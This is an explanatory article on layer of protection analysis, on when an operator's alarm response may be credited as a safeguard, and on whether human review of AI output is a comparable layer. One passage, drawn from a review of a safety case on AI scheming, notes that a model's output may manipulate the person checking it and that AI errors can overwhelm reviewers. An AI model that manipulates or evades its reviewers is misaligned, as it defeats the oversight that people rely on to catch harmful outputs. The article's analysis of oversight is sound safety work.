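# Crediting operator response as an independent protection layer, and whether human review of AI output qualifies

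## What does it mean to credit a protection layer?

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method for judging whether a plant has enough safeguards against a particular accident. Engineers at chemical works, refineries and fuel depots estimate how often a fault would start the accident, multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. Crediting a safeguard means including it in this calculation, which lowers the estimated frequency of the accident. Most of the method consists of rules for when a safeguard can be credited, whether it is a relief valve, an automatic shut-off or a person who answers an alarm.

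An initiating event is the fault or error that starts an accident sequence. An independent protection layer (IPL) is a safeguard that can stop the sequence by itself and shares no cause of failure with the initiating event or another credited safeguard. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it fails when needed. A PFD of 0.1 means one failure in ten demands, which engineers call a tenfold credit. A safeguard with a PFD of 1 earns no credit, even if staff find it useful.

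### Where the method came from

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook on the method, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001. According to the book, project teams used to argue over how many safeguards a process needed, and sometimes the loudest or most persistent person won. In the late 1980s the American chemical manufacturers' association put "sufficient layers of protection" into its code of practice. CCPS outlined a way to count them in 1993, and several companies then developed their own versions. At a conference in Atlanta in October 1997, the companies compared their versions and agreed that the method needed a book. The team that produced it included people from Dow, DuPont, Shell and Union Carbide.

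LOPA was developed partly to avoid buying unnecessary equipment. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) recall that early standards for automatic safety systems would have required a minimum grade of automatic trip for a given consequence, with little regard for the safeguards already in place. Bridges and Dowell, who helped to originate LOPA and now work for the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (PII), write that some of the originators needed the method to argue against such requirements. This history matters for crediting operators because a company that can claim a tenfold risk reduction for its staff does not have to buy hardware to provide that reduction.

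*Impact of "Guidelines for Independent Protection Layers and Initiating Events"* (Chastain, Bridges and Murphy, 2012) places LOPA between the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and quantitative risk assessment. In a HAZOP, a team works through the plant section by section, asks what could deviate from the design, and judges the risk from experience. A quantitative assessment models many possible outcomes in detail. LOPA estimates risk only to the nearest factor of ten and compensates for this imprecision with conservative rules. Its originators expected engineers to use it on perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the scenarios identified in a hazard study. Some of PII's clients insist on it for every scenario, and Bridges and colleagues guess that engineers have now completed several million LOPAs.

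### The calculation, with a tank that overfills

An analyst considers one cause and one consequence at a time. Suppose operators are filling a petrol tank from a pipeline and the level gauge they rely on sticks, so the tank overflows. The numbers below are round figures for illustration.

The gauge sticks once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. That is close to the lowest failure rate that British guidance allows for a plant's ordinary controls, the basic process control system (BPCS). A joint group of industry, unions and regulators set that limit in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published in 2009 after the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The limit is 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, unless the system meets the stricter standard for safety systems.

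Two layers can keep the stuck gauge from causing an overflow. The first, a separate high-level alarm that prompts an operator to stop the transfer, has a PFD of 0.1. The second, an automatic shut-off with its own sensor and valve, has a PFD of 0.01. The company's target is at most one overflow in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year.

With credit for the operator, the calculated frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, which exactly meets the tank's target. Without that credit, it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, ten times the target. The company must then reduce the frequency tenfold by other means, perhaps with a better shut-off. HSE uses LOPA in this way to determine how reliable the automatic system has to be, based on the shortfall against the target.

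Analysts calculate the two PFDs differently. For equipment with hidden faults, the average PFD is the rate of dangerous undetected failures times half the interval between tests, according to *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016), a set of slides from a specialist at HSE's laboratory. If the shut-off develops such a fault at a rate of 0.02 a year and technicians test it yearly, its PFD is 0.02 × ½ = 0.01. If they test it every five years, the PFD rises to 0.05 and the shut-off loses most of its credit. For a person, analysts use a human error probability as the PFD, which is the chance of failing at the task on a given occasion. That probability doesn't include a test interval, and Chambers notes that it is hard to establish whether an operator still performs as well as first estimated. The value of 0.1 for a person also applies only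 under certain conditions.

### Why the layers have to fail separately

The chance that both layers fail is the chance that the shut-off fails, times the chance that the operator fails *given that the shut-off has failed*. LOPA uses 0.1 for the second factor regardless of the first. That is correct only if the operator is just as likely to respond when the shut-off has failed as when it has worked.

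Suppose the alarm and the shut-off share one level switch, and the switch causes half of the shut-off's failures. When the switch fails, the operator hears no alarm, so both layers fail. The probability of both failing is then 0.005 from the switch plus roughly 0.005 × 0.1 from other causes, or about 0.0055, instead of the 0.001 expected if the layers were independent.

| Arrangement | Chance that the layers fail | Overflows a year |
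|---|---|---|
| Operator and shut-off fail independently | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| A shared switch causes half of the shut-off's failures | about 0.0055 | about 0.00055 |
| Every failure of the shut-off also silences the alarm | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Shut-off alone, no credit for the operator | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The last two rows agree. An operator who always fails along with the shut-off adds no protection against this accident, and one who fails along with it half the time cuts the risk by a factor of about 1.8, well below ten. But an analyst who had not noticed the shared switch would write 0.0001 on the worksheet in each of the first three cases, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

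For this reason, Bridges and colleagues hold that LOPA cannot be used where layers are not independent, and that the analyst has to turn to event trees or fault trees, which can represent a shared cause. HSE is a little more permissive. In its simplest form of LOPA, it counts a proposed layer that shares a sensor, a valve or an operator with another layer as part of that other layer. In a more detailed study, the team may argue for "sufficient" independence, but it has to examine how each element can fail, and HSE warns against underestimating common causes of failure.

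### The fuller formula

Real scenarios have several causes, and a fault does not always lead to harm. Appendix 2 of HSE's guidance therefore gives a longer expression, which in slightly simplified notation reads:

F = Σᵢ ( fᵢ × Πₘ Eᵢₘ × Πⱼ PFDᵢⱼ × Πₖ Cᵢₖ )

- F is the yearly frequency of the consequence, summed over all initiating events i.
- fᵢ is the yearly frequency of initiating event i.
- Eᵢₘ is the probability that enabling condition m holds when event i occurs.
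- PFDᵢⱼ is the probability that layer j fails on demand after event i.
- Cᵢₖ is the probability that conditional modifier k lets the consequence follow.

The sign Σ means "add up" and Π means "multiply together".

Each cause adds to the total overflow frequency. When the initiating event is a human error, its frequency is the number of times a year that someone does the task multiplied by the human error probability. If staff elsewhere on the site route fuel 100 times a year and send it to our tank by mistake once in a thousand times, they add another 0.1 initiating events a year. With the same two layers, this adds another 0.0001 overflows a year. Each cause meets the target alone, but together they produce twice the target frequency.

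An enabling condition is a state that has to hold for the accident to happen, but is not itself a failure or a safeguard. For example, a tank can overflow only while it is filling. If it fills for 876 of the 8,760 hours in a year, an analyst can multiply the frequency of a stuck gauge by 0.1 only if somebody reliably checks the gauge before each transfer. Otherwise, a gauge that stuck last week will still be stuck when the filling starts. AIChE, the chemical engineers' institute, therefore allows this adjustment only for faults that are immediately apparent or that staff reliably find and correct before the risky period begins.

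Conditional modifiers mostly concern what happens after the release, such as whether the vapour ignites, whether anyone is nearby and whether that person dies. HSE mostly declines to publish standard values for them because it has found that people copy such values without the caveats. Modifiers have to be independent too. If the procedure sends operators to investigate a suspected leak, the analyst can no longer assume a low probability that anyone is in the danger zone. Bridges and colleagues set that probability to 1 where the response to an alarm is to go to the area. They advise leaving out both modifiers and enabling conditions, and report that some analysts who find a frequency too high add them until it is low enough.

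The limit for the result depends on the harm. For an accident that kills between two and ten people, HSE's matrix treats a frequency below once in a million years as broadly acceptable. Between that and once in 10,000 years, a company must show that it has reduced the risk as low as is reasonably practicable. The target of 0.0001 for our tank applies to overflows, and an analyst must not compare a frequency of overflows with a criterion for deaths, or the reverse.

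### What any layer has to satisfy

HSE requires every layer to be effective, independent and auditable. CCPS lists seven core attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. HSE's three requirements imply much of the CCPS list, for instance that nobody can bypass the layer unnoticed and that somebody reviews the credit when the plant changes.

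A layer is effective if it can prevent the specific consequence being considered, by itself and in time. The wall around a petrol tank may keep spilt fuel out of a river and so be credited against pollution, but it can't be credited against an explosion because it does not stop a vapour cloud from forming.

The credit also covers everything the layer needs to work. Bridges and colleagues give the example of relief valves, which open when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. Studies by several companies found that the valves themselves had a PFD between 0.001 and 0.02. But there was a chance of about 0.01 to 0.04 that someone had left the isolation valve in the same pipe shut, sometimes with a tag certifying that it was open. The committee that wrote CCPS's later guidelines therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1, which is only a tenfold credit, until a site proves by independent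 audit that its people do better or installs something more reliable than a tag.

This is why a value from a handbook is only a starting point. According to Bridges and colleagues, one of the major problems in current practice is that analysts pick PFDs from a list while nobody validates the actual layer or maintains it to that standard. If a plant's own tests show a worse figure, the plant's figure replaces the handbook's. HSE's audit questions cover how the layer's performance could degrade, what staff must check to find out, how often they must check, and how the company knows that the checks are happening. Credit for human tasks needs the same checking. When HSE reviewed early LOPA studies of fuel tanks after Buncefield, it found failings that included over-optimistic human error probabilities and double counting of the benefit from human tasks.

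### Detect, decide, act

A layer must also be complete. HSE requires it to have the means to detect the approaching hazard, decide what to do about it, and act in time to bring it under control. Chambers shortens this to "detect – think – do" and remarks that claims for operators often cover only detection.

A high-level alarm is therefore not a protection layer on its own, even if its sensor is entirely separate from the ordinary gauge, because it only detects the high level. The full layer consists of the alarm, the operator, the display or panel that alerts the operator, any radio or telephone the response depends on, and the valve or pump that stops the flow. If any of these is missing, the rest may improve another layer but get no credit of their own. When a person does the detecting, deciding and acting, engineers call the layer a human IPL, and its PFD has to cover the equipment the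 person relies on as well as the person.

### The same arithmetic for AI

Writers on AI safety have begun to describe human review in similar terms. In human review, a person checks an AI system's output or proposed action and can reject or correct it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats human oversight as a deliberate layer of an AI system's safety and control infrastructure, from which people monitor the task and intervene. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) applies LOPA to a process plant where people and AI work together, calculates an accident probability of one in ten million, and concludes that human participation does much to compensate for AI failure. A LOPA result that small depends on the assumption behind the first row of the table above.

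Others doubt that AI developers can rely on the reviewer in this way. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, and Google DeepMind wrote one to show that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) builds on weaknesses that the company had itself identified, and objects that the case does not specify the oversight in operational terms. It adds that AI systems are more prone than human employees to fail in the same way at the same time, and can produce more than people can realistically check. Reviewers also suffer from alert fatigue, time pressure and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. A model's output may also manipulate the person checking it. In the tank example,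 this would be like a stuck gauge that also silenced the alarm, and the operator's probability of failure would rise from 0.1 towards 1.

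## What must hold before an operator's response is credited, and for how much?

In the tank example, the operator's response to the high-level alarm has a PFD of 0.1. The company may use that figure only if it can show that the response would work. Several engineering bodies and regulators have published lists of what it has to show, and these lists overlap a good deal. Under all of them, one person's response to an alarm usually counts for a tenfold reduction in risk and seldom for more, though the reasons partly differ.

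### The published lists

CCPS accepted human IPLs in its 2001 textbook and its 2015 guidelines, and both give criteria for them. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out the 2015 criteria and adds PII's advice on how to meet them.

The international standards IEC 61511 and IEC 62682 also apply. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, logic and valves to bring a plant to a safe state, and IEC 62682 covers alarm management. HSE's inspectors use the British editions of both. For alarms that need an operator to act, they use HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* (OG47). For any instrumented function that claims no more than a tenfold reduction, they also use HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*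 (OG46).

In *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), the French industrial safety institute INERIS presents Omega 20, its method for scoring these barriers.

| List | What must hold before a response earns credit | Size of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| CCPS guidelines (2015), as Bridges and colleagues report them | No single failure disables this layer and another one. The person can do the task in time, with suitable tools, procedures and training. The site tests the response, keeps data to support the PFD and audits the testing. | Tenfold |
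| IEC 61511, as HSE and INERIS report it | A function that claims more than a tenfold reduction meets the whole standard. An operator may form part of such a function. | Tenfold, as a typical value for answering an alarm |
| OG46 and OG47 from HSE, with IEC 62682 | The function includes a sensor, an alarm, an operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. Staff are competent, the specification is unambiguous, and the company inspects, maintains and tests the equipment. Control and safety functions are independent wherever reasonably practicable. | Up to tenfold, or more if the function meets IEC 61511 |
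| Omega 20 from INERIS | The person and the equipment do not depend on the cause of the accident. The action achieves its purpose, and the person has the knowledge, tools and protection to perform it. The response takes much less time than the accident. | None, tenfold or hundredfold, according to a score |

CCPS, HSE and INERIS all require a layer that does not depend on whatever caused the problem, and a competent person with the equipment to carry out a defined action. CCPS and INERIS also explicitly require enough time to act. OG46 does not list time, but *Managing alarms support operational discipline* (2016) notes that under IEC 62682 an alarm is valid only if it signals an abnormal condition and requires a timely response. An alarm that staff can safely ignore is therefore not valid, whatever its PFD. *Using Alarms as a Layer of Protection*, from exida, a consultancy that sells alarm-management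 software, summarises the requirements for any layer as specific, auditable, independent and dependable.

The lists differ in how strictly they require independence. INERIS stops the assessment if the operator, or any equipment the operator uses, depends on the cause of the accident. HSE asks for independence "wherever reasonably practicable", so a company could argue that full independence is not reasonably practicable in its case.

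They differ more on what counts as proof. PII prefers test results from the site's own staff. INERIS relies on the judgement of a working group that has visited the plant and heard from the people who do the job. It strongly recommends exercises, but it leaves maintaining training and auditing performance to the company's management system, which Omega 20 does not assess. A French decree of September 2005 fills part of that gap by allowing a safety measure to count towards the estimated probability of an accident only if the company tests and maintains it.

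HSE's alarm guidance, OG47, covers how a company should manage the alarm and the equipment around it, but not what reliability to assign to the operator. HSE explains that the methods for estimating human reliability need experts to apply them and are open to user error. An inspector who follows OG47 can therefore find that an alarm is well managed and still not know whether 0.1 is the right figure for the operator.

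None of this settles whether a company should use a person at all. According to Bridges and colleagues, neither CCPS book explains when a human layer is the best choice. CCPS leaves that decision to the team that carries out the hazard study or, failing that, to the LOPA analyst.

### How Omega 20 scores a response

Omega 20 recognises two kinds of human barrier. A verification barrier is a check made before a dangerous activity starts, such as testing a pipe for leaks before use. A compensation barrier is a response to something that has already begun to go wrong, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a reactor climbs. Ordinary production work, such as loading a reactor, does not count as a barrier.

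Once a barrier has passed the conditions on independence, effectiveness and time, the working group gives it a confidence level. The scale works in powers of ten:

| Confidence level | PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | from 0.001 up to 0.01 | hundredfold |
| 1 | from 0.01 up to 0.1 | tenfold |
| 0 | 0.1 or worse | none |

Every human barrier starts at level 2. The group then considers how the person gets the information, works out what to do, and carries it out. For each step, it subtracts nothing if conditions are good, one level if they are fair, and two if they are poor.

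Suppose the alarm on our petrol tank has its own distinct sound and light, but the operator is also watching several other transfers. The group subtracts one level for detection. A written procedure gives a single action for this alarm, so the group subtracts nothing for diagnosis. The operator can stop the transfer with one nearby button and has plenty of time, so the group subtracts nothing for the action. The barrier ends at level 1 and is credited with a tenfold reduction. If the operator instead had to stop a pump and then close two valves in a strict order, the group would subtract another level for the action, and the response would receive no credit.

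Two further rules can lower the barrier's level. It drops to zero if several people take part and their responsibilities are unclear or their messages are ambiguous. If the response depends on technical equipment, analysts rate the equipment separately and give the whole barrier the lower of the two levels.

INERIS uses broad classes because it distrusts finer estimates of human reliability. In 1985 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had fifteen teams of experts from eleven countries estimate the probability of human failure in the same sequence of events at a nuclear site. The methods proved hard to apply, and the results depended heavily on the experts' judgement. INERIS therefore starts from a nominal human failure probability of 0.01, which analysts may raise but not lower.

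The group must also compare the written procedure with the way people really work. INERIS argues that nobody applies a safety rule mechanically, because operators constantly adjust to conditions that the rule's author did not foresee. INERIS deliberately kept its three-step model of the operator simple. It acknowledges that the model leaves out safety culture, trust in procedures and relations between colleagues, and that these sometimes matter more than anything the method scores.

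Omega 20 allows more credit than LOPA for a single person working under good conditions, a hundredfold reduction. But it gives no credit for a response with a PFD of exactly 0.1, which falls into its level 0 but earns a tenfold credit in LOPA. French inspectors are more cautious about the higher levels. Their ministry's guidance normally allows only level 1 for the operator who runs the process, and reserves level 2 for someone else who makes a second check.

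INERIS is wary of second checks. Suppose a production operator measures the acidity of a mixture before a reaction starts, and the company's laboratory then measures it again. If each check deserved level 2 and they were fully independent, the two would add up to level 4, a ten-thousandfold reduction in risk. INERIS credits the pair with level 3 at most, because people who trust each other may informally agree on who really does the checking.

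### Where the value of 0.1 comes from

INERIS quotes typical probabilities of human failure from an annex to IEC 61511. A trained person who is not under stress fails between once in 100 and once in 10,000 occasions. A person under stress fails at least half the time. An operator responding to an alarm fails once in 10 occasions. These figures are orders of magnitude and do not account for the particular task or its conditions.

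Research on human error gives some support for the figure. Bridges and colleagues cite Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for nuclear power plants, in which a control-room worker with at least ten minutes has a 90 per cent chance of diagnosing a fault correctly. Bridges and colleagues put the best observed performance for diagnosing and answering a critical alarm at one failure in ten or slightly better. For a step in a written procedure, the best is about one mistake in a hundred. Both figures assume excellent control of fatigue, training, procedures and displays, and they say few sites achieve this for all four.

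The alarm equipment also limits the credit. A company cannot claim a PFD below 0.1 for a system that does not meet IEC 61511, according to *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), which HSE commissioned from its laboratory and published as RR716. The limit applies even if a detailed analysis of the plant produces a lower figure. Most alarms run through systems that do not meet the standard, and a response that depends on one of them earns no more than a tenfold credit, however reliable the operator is.

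Because LOPA works in factors of ten, the smallest credit a layer normally earns is a tenfold reduction. In PII's method, an operator whose calculated PFD is above 0.1 earns no credit. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar (2017), in *Plug the Holes in the Swiss Cheese Model*, also stop counting a layer as an IPL if it performs poorly, with a failure rate above 10 per cent and perhaps approaching 50.

So most companies may claim a failure probability no lower than 0.1, which is also the highest that qualifies for credit. If operators at a site fail slightly more often than the analyst assumed, the correct credit falls from a tenfold risk reduction to none.

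The margin is smaller still because the layer includes the alarm as well as the person. Suppose the alarm equipment and the operator each have a PFD of 0.1. The layer works only if both work, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it fails with a probability of 0.19, nearly twice the limit. In the tank example, this would raise the calculated frequency from 0.0001 to 0.00019 overflows a year.

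For the whole layer to fail no more than once in 10 demands (0.1), the operator and the equipment must each fail less often than that. If the equipment fails once in 100 demands, the operator can fail about nine times in 100. If the equipment fails once in 20 demands, the operator can fail only about five times in 100, which is a lower rate than Bridges and colleagues give for people under excellent conditions. An analyst who writes 0.1 for "alarm and operator" should therefore be able to say how much of it comes from each part.

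### Claiming more than tenfold

OG47 divides alarms that protect against major accidents into two classes, with the boundary at a PFD of 0.1. A *low integrity safety instrumented alarm function* reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, and a *safety instrumented alarm function* reduces it by more than ten. Under IEC 62682, the company must treat both classes as "highly managed", with more documentation, training, maintenance and testing than general alarms receive.

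For an alarm credited with up to a tenfold risk reduction, the company follows OG46. The company has to keep accurate diagrams and records of settings, look for deterioration and unexpected modifications, test for dangerous faults that would otherwise stay hidden, and control changes, including who can access the software. HSE expects companies to carry out these ordinary engineering duties even where nobody has yet worked out how much risk reduction the plant needs.

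If the company claims more than a tenfold risk reduction, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together become a safety instrumented system, and all of IEC 61511 applies. The standard grades such systems by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers a probability of failure on demand between 0.1 and 0.01, and SIL 2 covers one between 0.01 and 0.001.

Meeting the standard takes much more than showing a low failure rate. According to Chambers and colleagues, the company first determines from a hazard study what the function must do, then designs a system to do it, and guards against mistakes in design and specification as well as random breakdowns. Showing that an existing system complies is difficult because its development records are often insufficient, especially if it contains programmable parts. For a simple hard-wired system, evidence of design, reliability, maintenance and testing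 may be enough.

This division gives companies a strong reason to stop at 0.1. To claim a hundredfold risk reduction for operator response, a company has to engineer the alarm to the same standard as an automatic shut-off, and the protection still depends on a person responding correctly.

PII has not entirely settled what would justify a better value. Bridges and colleagues reprint validation advice that was drafted for the 2015 CCPS guidelines but cut before publication. Under that advice, a site can use its own data to claim higher reliability than generic figures support, and larger claims should have stronger evidence. Yet the same paper limits a human response to 0.1 in any LOPA. A site with excellent test results would therefore need a more detailed kind of analysis to justify a larger credit.

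Stack and Delanoy (2010) set a similar limit in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*. Their tool, which Dow has used, estimates whether an operator's response deserves one credit, meaning a tenfold reduction in risk. It can also indicate that more credit might be possible, but assessing two credits is beyond its scope.

### How far companies disagree

Companies set very different limits on this credit. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) drew on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners worldwide, which Todd Stauffer of exida presented. Some companies allowed no credit for alarms in LOPA, while others allowed a hundredfold risk reduction, equivalent to SIL 2.

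The choice of how much credit to allow changes the result more than most other decisions in the study. Two companies could assess the stuck gauge in the tank example with the same tank, alarm and operator, and the one that allows a hundredfold reduction would calculate one overflow in 100,000 years, while the one that allows none would calculate one in 1,000 years.

Companies that refuse the credit do so because they doubt that people perform well enough when it matters. exida's *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* uses a PFD of 0.2 for the operator in its sample calculation and suggests that even this 80 per cent success rate might be generous. Safety-critical alarms tend to sound during major upsets, when much else is going wrong and the operator may already be tired. The paper also cites a review of 100 major plant accidents in which operator failure was the second most common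 cause, after mechanical fatigue of equipment. That ranking is weaker evidence than the argument about upsets, because the review did not count the times when an operator responded correctly and no accident followed. It shows that operators contribute to accidents, but not how often they fail to answer an alarm.

Bridges and colleagues regard the refusal to credit human layers as a prejudice. They write that many organisations avoid these layers because "humans are human", but that instrumented systems fail too. Unlike an automatic trip, a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down the plant unnecessarily.

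Their point about instruments is sound. If equipment can earn credit despite sometimes failing, a person can too, provided the evidence is as good. They accept that condition, criticise organisations that claim a PFD of 0.1 simply for having a procedure and a training programme, and want each site to test its people. The advantage in recognising false alarms is less clear, because an operator who is free to dismiss a false alarm can also dismiss a true one, and the PFD has to include that mistake. Both sides have a commercial interest, as exida sells alarm-management services and PII sells advice on human reliability.

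In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot calls it relatively common for companies to credit operator response, and asks whether they put enough effort into making sure that the response has a 90 per cent chance of success.

### What fifteen fuel-storage studies claimed

RR716 shows how companies applied the conditions after the Buncefield explosion. HSE gave its laboratory 15 LOPA studies submitted by operators of fuel-storage sites. The studies covered the overfilling of tanks that mostly held petrol. Chambers and colleagues examined seven in detail and tabulated figures from all 15.

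In 11 of the 15 studies, two claimed layers relied on an operator. The tank's ordinary gauge raised a high-level alarm and, if the level kept rising, a separate sensor raised a high-high alarm. An operator was supposed to respond to each. In the other four studies, an automatic trip closed the import valve at the higher level.

The most common problem across all 15 studies was that analysts took figures from tables in IEC 61511 without sufficient justification. They usually gave the gauge equipment a PFD of 0.1 and the operator another 0.1, with no evidence from the site for either. Nine studies did at least combine the two correctly, using 0.19 for one or more layers. Five of these used 0.19 for two layers and multiplied the values to get about 0.036, a 28-fold reduction in risk from alarms and operators alone.

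That multiplication is correct only if the two layers are independent, and many studies failed to show that they were. Often the same level sensor or the same programmable controller appeared in both. The reviewers also found that operators who were already busy with the transfer commonly had to answer the alarms too. Four of the companies illustrate the range:

| Company | Layers that relied on people | PFDs claimed | What the reviewers found |
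|---|---|---|---|
| A | One operator watches the gauges, and another answers a separate hard-wired alarm | 0.19 and 0.19 | Reasonable if the layers are truly independent, but with no evidence for the figures |
| B | A supervisor answers the gauge alarm, and a pipeline company stops its pump after a float-switch alarm | 0.079 and 0.025 | Both alarms used one controller, and neither layer could claim better than 0.1 |
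| D | Operators stop the transfer by hand after a gauge alarm or a hard-wired high-high alarm | 0.19 and 0.19 | Both layers needed the same operator to act |
| E | A control-room operator closes valves after a gauge alarm or a separate high-level alarm | 0.1 and 0.085 | The same operator appeared to answer both, so one layer should go |

Company A came closest to meeting the conditions, since it claimed separate sensors and separate people. But its study did not specify whether the response to the alarm followed a formal, auditable procedure. It also left out the radios, the site valves and the ship's pumps, which the operator needed to stop the transfer. For the gauge layer, it did not specify what the operator would do on seeing a high level.

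Company B had done the most work on human error. Its analysts used the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which adjusts a basic error rate for conditions such as time pressure and inexperience. They put the chance that the supervisor would fail to act at 0.078, close to the usual 0.1, and the reviewers thought the detailed analysis supported the standard limit. However, some of the human error figures in the company's calculation did not match its own HEART results, which weakens that support. The analysts had taken some of these figures from a worked example in earlier industry guidance, which used made-up values to demonstrate the method.

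Several companies counted the operator's vigilance more than once. Company A's study started with 14 ethanol deliveries a year and multiplied by 0.001 for a third party's failure to measure the ship's load correctly, 0.001 for a ship with too much fuel, and 0.1 for an operator's failure to monitor the transfer. This gave 0.0000014 a year, or about once in 700,000 years, before the analyst applied any protection layer. The study then took credit for an operator who watched the gauges. The reviewers doubted that the checks were independent of each other and warned that the study might have counted the monitoring twice.

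Partly for this reason, the studies disagreed about how often initiating events would occur. For ethanol, these events totaled about 0.0002 a year in Company A's study and nearly 12 in Company B's. Company B made 192 transfers a year, about 14 times as many as Company A, but that explains only a small part of the 50,000-fold difference. The reviewers thought that Company A's figures were too low and that Company B's might be too high. With frequencies this uncertain, a result that narrowly meets its target means very little. Only one of the 15 studies tested how far its conclusion depended on an assumption.

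Company G went further and multiplied its result by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for the site's fire alarm and emergency procedures. The reviewers advised removing both factors. An operator's response earns no credit unless the operator is trained, so counting training separately credits it twice.

RR716's reviewers took the documents at face value and had no other knowledge of the sites, so a plant may have had independence that its study failed to show. The studies also all concerned one kind of accident in one country, when companies were still learning to apply the method to fuel tanks. But the missing justification still matters, because a company that has not written down why it gave its operator a failure probability of 0.1 has no reasoning to recheck when the plant or the staffing changes.

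Most of the studies, eleven in all, recommended adding a SIL-rated safety system rather than relying on operators alone. The system would either replace the separate high-level alarm or work alongside the existing layers, typically by closing the import valve automatically. The reviewers supported this because of the problems they had found, and noted that HSE prefers independent automatic shut-off wherever possible.

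## Is human review of AI output the same kind of layer?

An operator who answers the tank's high-level alarm detects a problem, decides what to do and acts. Human review of AI output involves the same steps. The AI system's error is the initiating event, and the reviewer detects it, decides whether to accept the output, and prevents harm by rejecting it. An analyst could therefore enter a reviewer in the same column of a LOPA worksheet as the operator. But the two people look for different things, which occur at different rates, and this affects what a failure probability such as 0.1 would mean.

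### Four ways to arrange a review

Suppose a company uses an AI system to prepare supplier payments, and the system sometimes enters the wrong account or amount. A clerk can guard against these errors in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the clerk does | Nearest equivalent at a fuel depot | Can it stop a wrong payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output before release | Reads each payment, then releases or rejects it | A second person checks the valves before each transfer | Yes |
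| Review of flagged outputs only | Reads the payments that software marks as doubtful | An operator answers an alarm | Only if the software flags it |
| Live supervision of an acting system | Watches the AI system make payments and can halt it | An operator watches a tank fill | Only if the clerk notices in time |
| Sampling afterwards | Reads a selection of payments already made | An auditor inspects past records | No |

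Human review comes closest to an alarm response when the reviewer sees only flagged outputs. The flagging software takes the place of the level sensor, and an analyst would have to include its failures in the PFD, because the clerk never sees a wrong payment that the software doesn't flag.

In live supervision, nothing prompts the clerk. HSE has separate advice for fuel depots where staff must notice an overflow themselves. It says the company should consider how many people are on site, whether a procedure sets out the checks, and what other duties the operator has. Occasional, unscheduled checks earn no credit. Operators are more likely to detect an overflow when they have time formally set aside to look at the tanks at fixed intervals. By that standard, a clerk who glances at the AI system's activity between other jobs would earn no credit, even with a stop button on the desk.

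Checking a sample of payments after they have been made cannot prevent errors in those payments, but it can reveal an error that keeps recurring. If the clerk reads a random 2 per cent of payments and can recognise the error, the company will on average have made 50 payments (1 ÷ 0.02) with that error by the time one appears in the sample. Correcting the system then lowers the frequency of future errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* uses the term "systemic oversight" for this kind of work, and "real-time oversight" for correcting a single output before it does harm.

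Approval of every output is harder to classify. HSE counts the people who carry out the normal control of a tank as part of the basic process control system, along with its sensors and valves. If every payment needs the clerk's approval, the clerk is part of the ordinary payment process in much the same way. An analyst would then include the clerk's mistakes in the frequency of the initiating event rather than list the clerk as a separate layer. INERIS might count the clerk as a barrier, since its Omega 20 method recognises a check made before a dangerous activity as one.

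*Keeping an Eye on AI* separates the two roles in its example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. It counts the radiologists who use the tool to reach a diagnosis as part of the task, and the senior radiologist who audits their decisions as part of the oversight.

A company could defend including the clerk's review in the AI system's error rate or crediting it as a separate layer, but it can't do both. If the company measured that error rate by counting the wrong payments that reached suppliers while the clerk was approving each one, the rate already reflects the clerk's corrections. Crediting the clerk with a further tenfold reduction would count the same work twice.

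### Errors that nobody has specified

The tank alarm sounds at a level that engineers chose in advance, and it has one meaning. A reviewer usually has to find out whether anything is wrong. For example, a payment may go to the wrong account, repeat an earlier one, or match a forged invoice.

This difference affects the credit under the rules in the 2026 paper on human IPLs by Bridges and colleagues. They allow five minutes for the decision when the operator has an unambiguous cue, a simple process and little to diagnose, and ten minutes when the process is complex and the operator has to work out the cause. Both times assume a decision aid, such as a troubleshooting guide. If the operator has to diagnose a novel fault, Bridges and colleagues do not accept the response as an IPL in LOPA.

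The exclusion fits their other conditions. A credited response needs a limit that triggers it, a guide for the operator to follow, and evidence that operators succeed. Nobody can write a guide or run a drill for a fault nobody has thought of. People may still handle new faults well, and a company may have good reason to rely on them, but LOPA provides no figure for such responses.

The outright ban comes from PII. HSE's milder guidance on the same problem is that an operator who has never met a situation may not know the correct response unless training or drills cover it. HSE adds that this may well happen at a well-run site, because few things go wrong there. It also advises caution about crediting an alarm if the operator may need to ask a supervisor what to do.

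Not every review involves a novel fault. A clerk who compares each account number with a register of approved suppliers is checking for a specified error against a written criterion, whereas a clerk who reads the payment to see whether it looks right has to diagnose any fault that may be there. Even where the fault is not novel, Bridges and colleagues accept a PFD of 0.1 on expert judgement alone only if the response has explicit criteria and instructions. Otherwise, the site has to calculate a figure from its working conditions or test its people.

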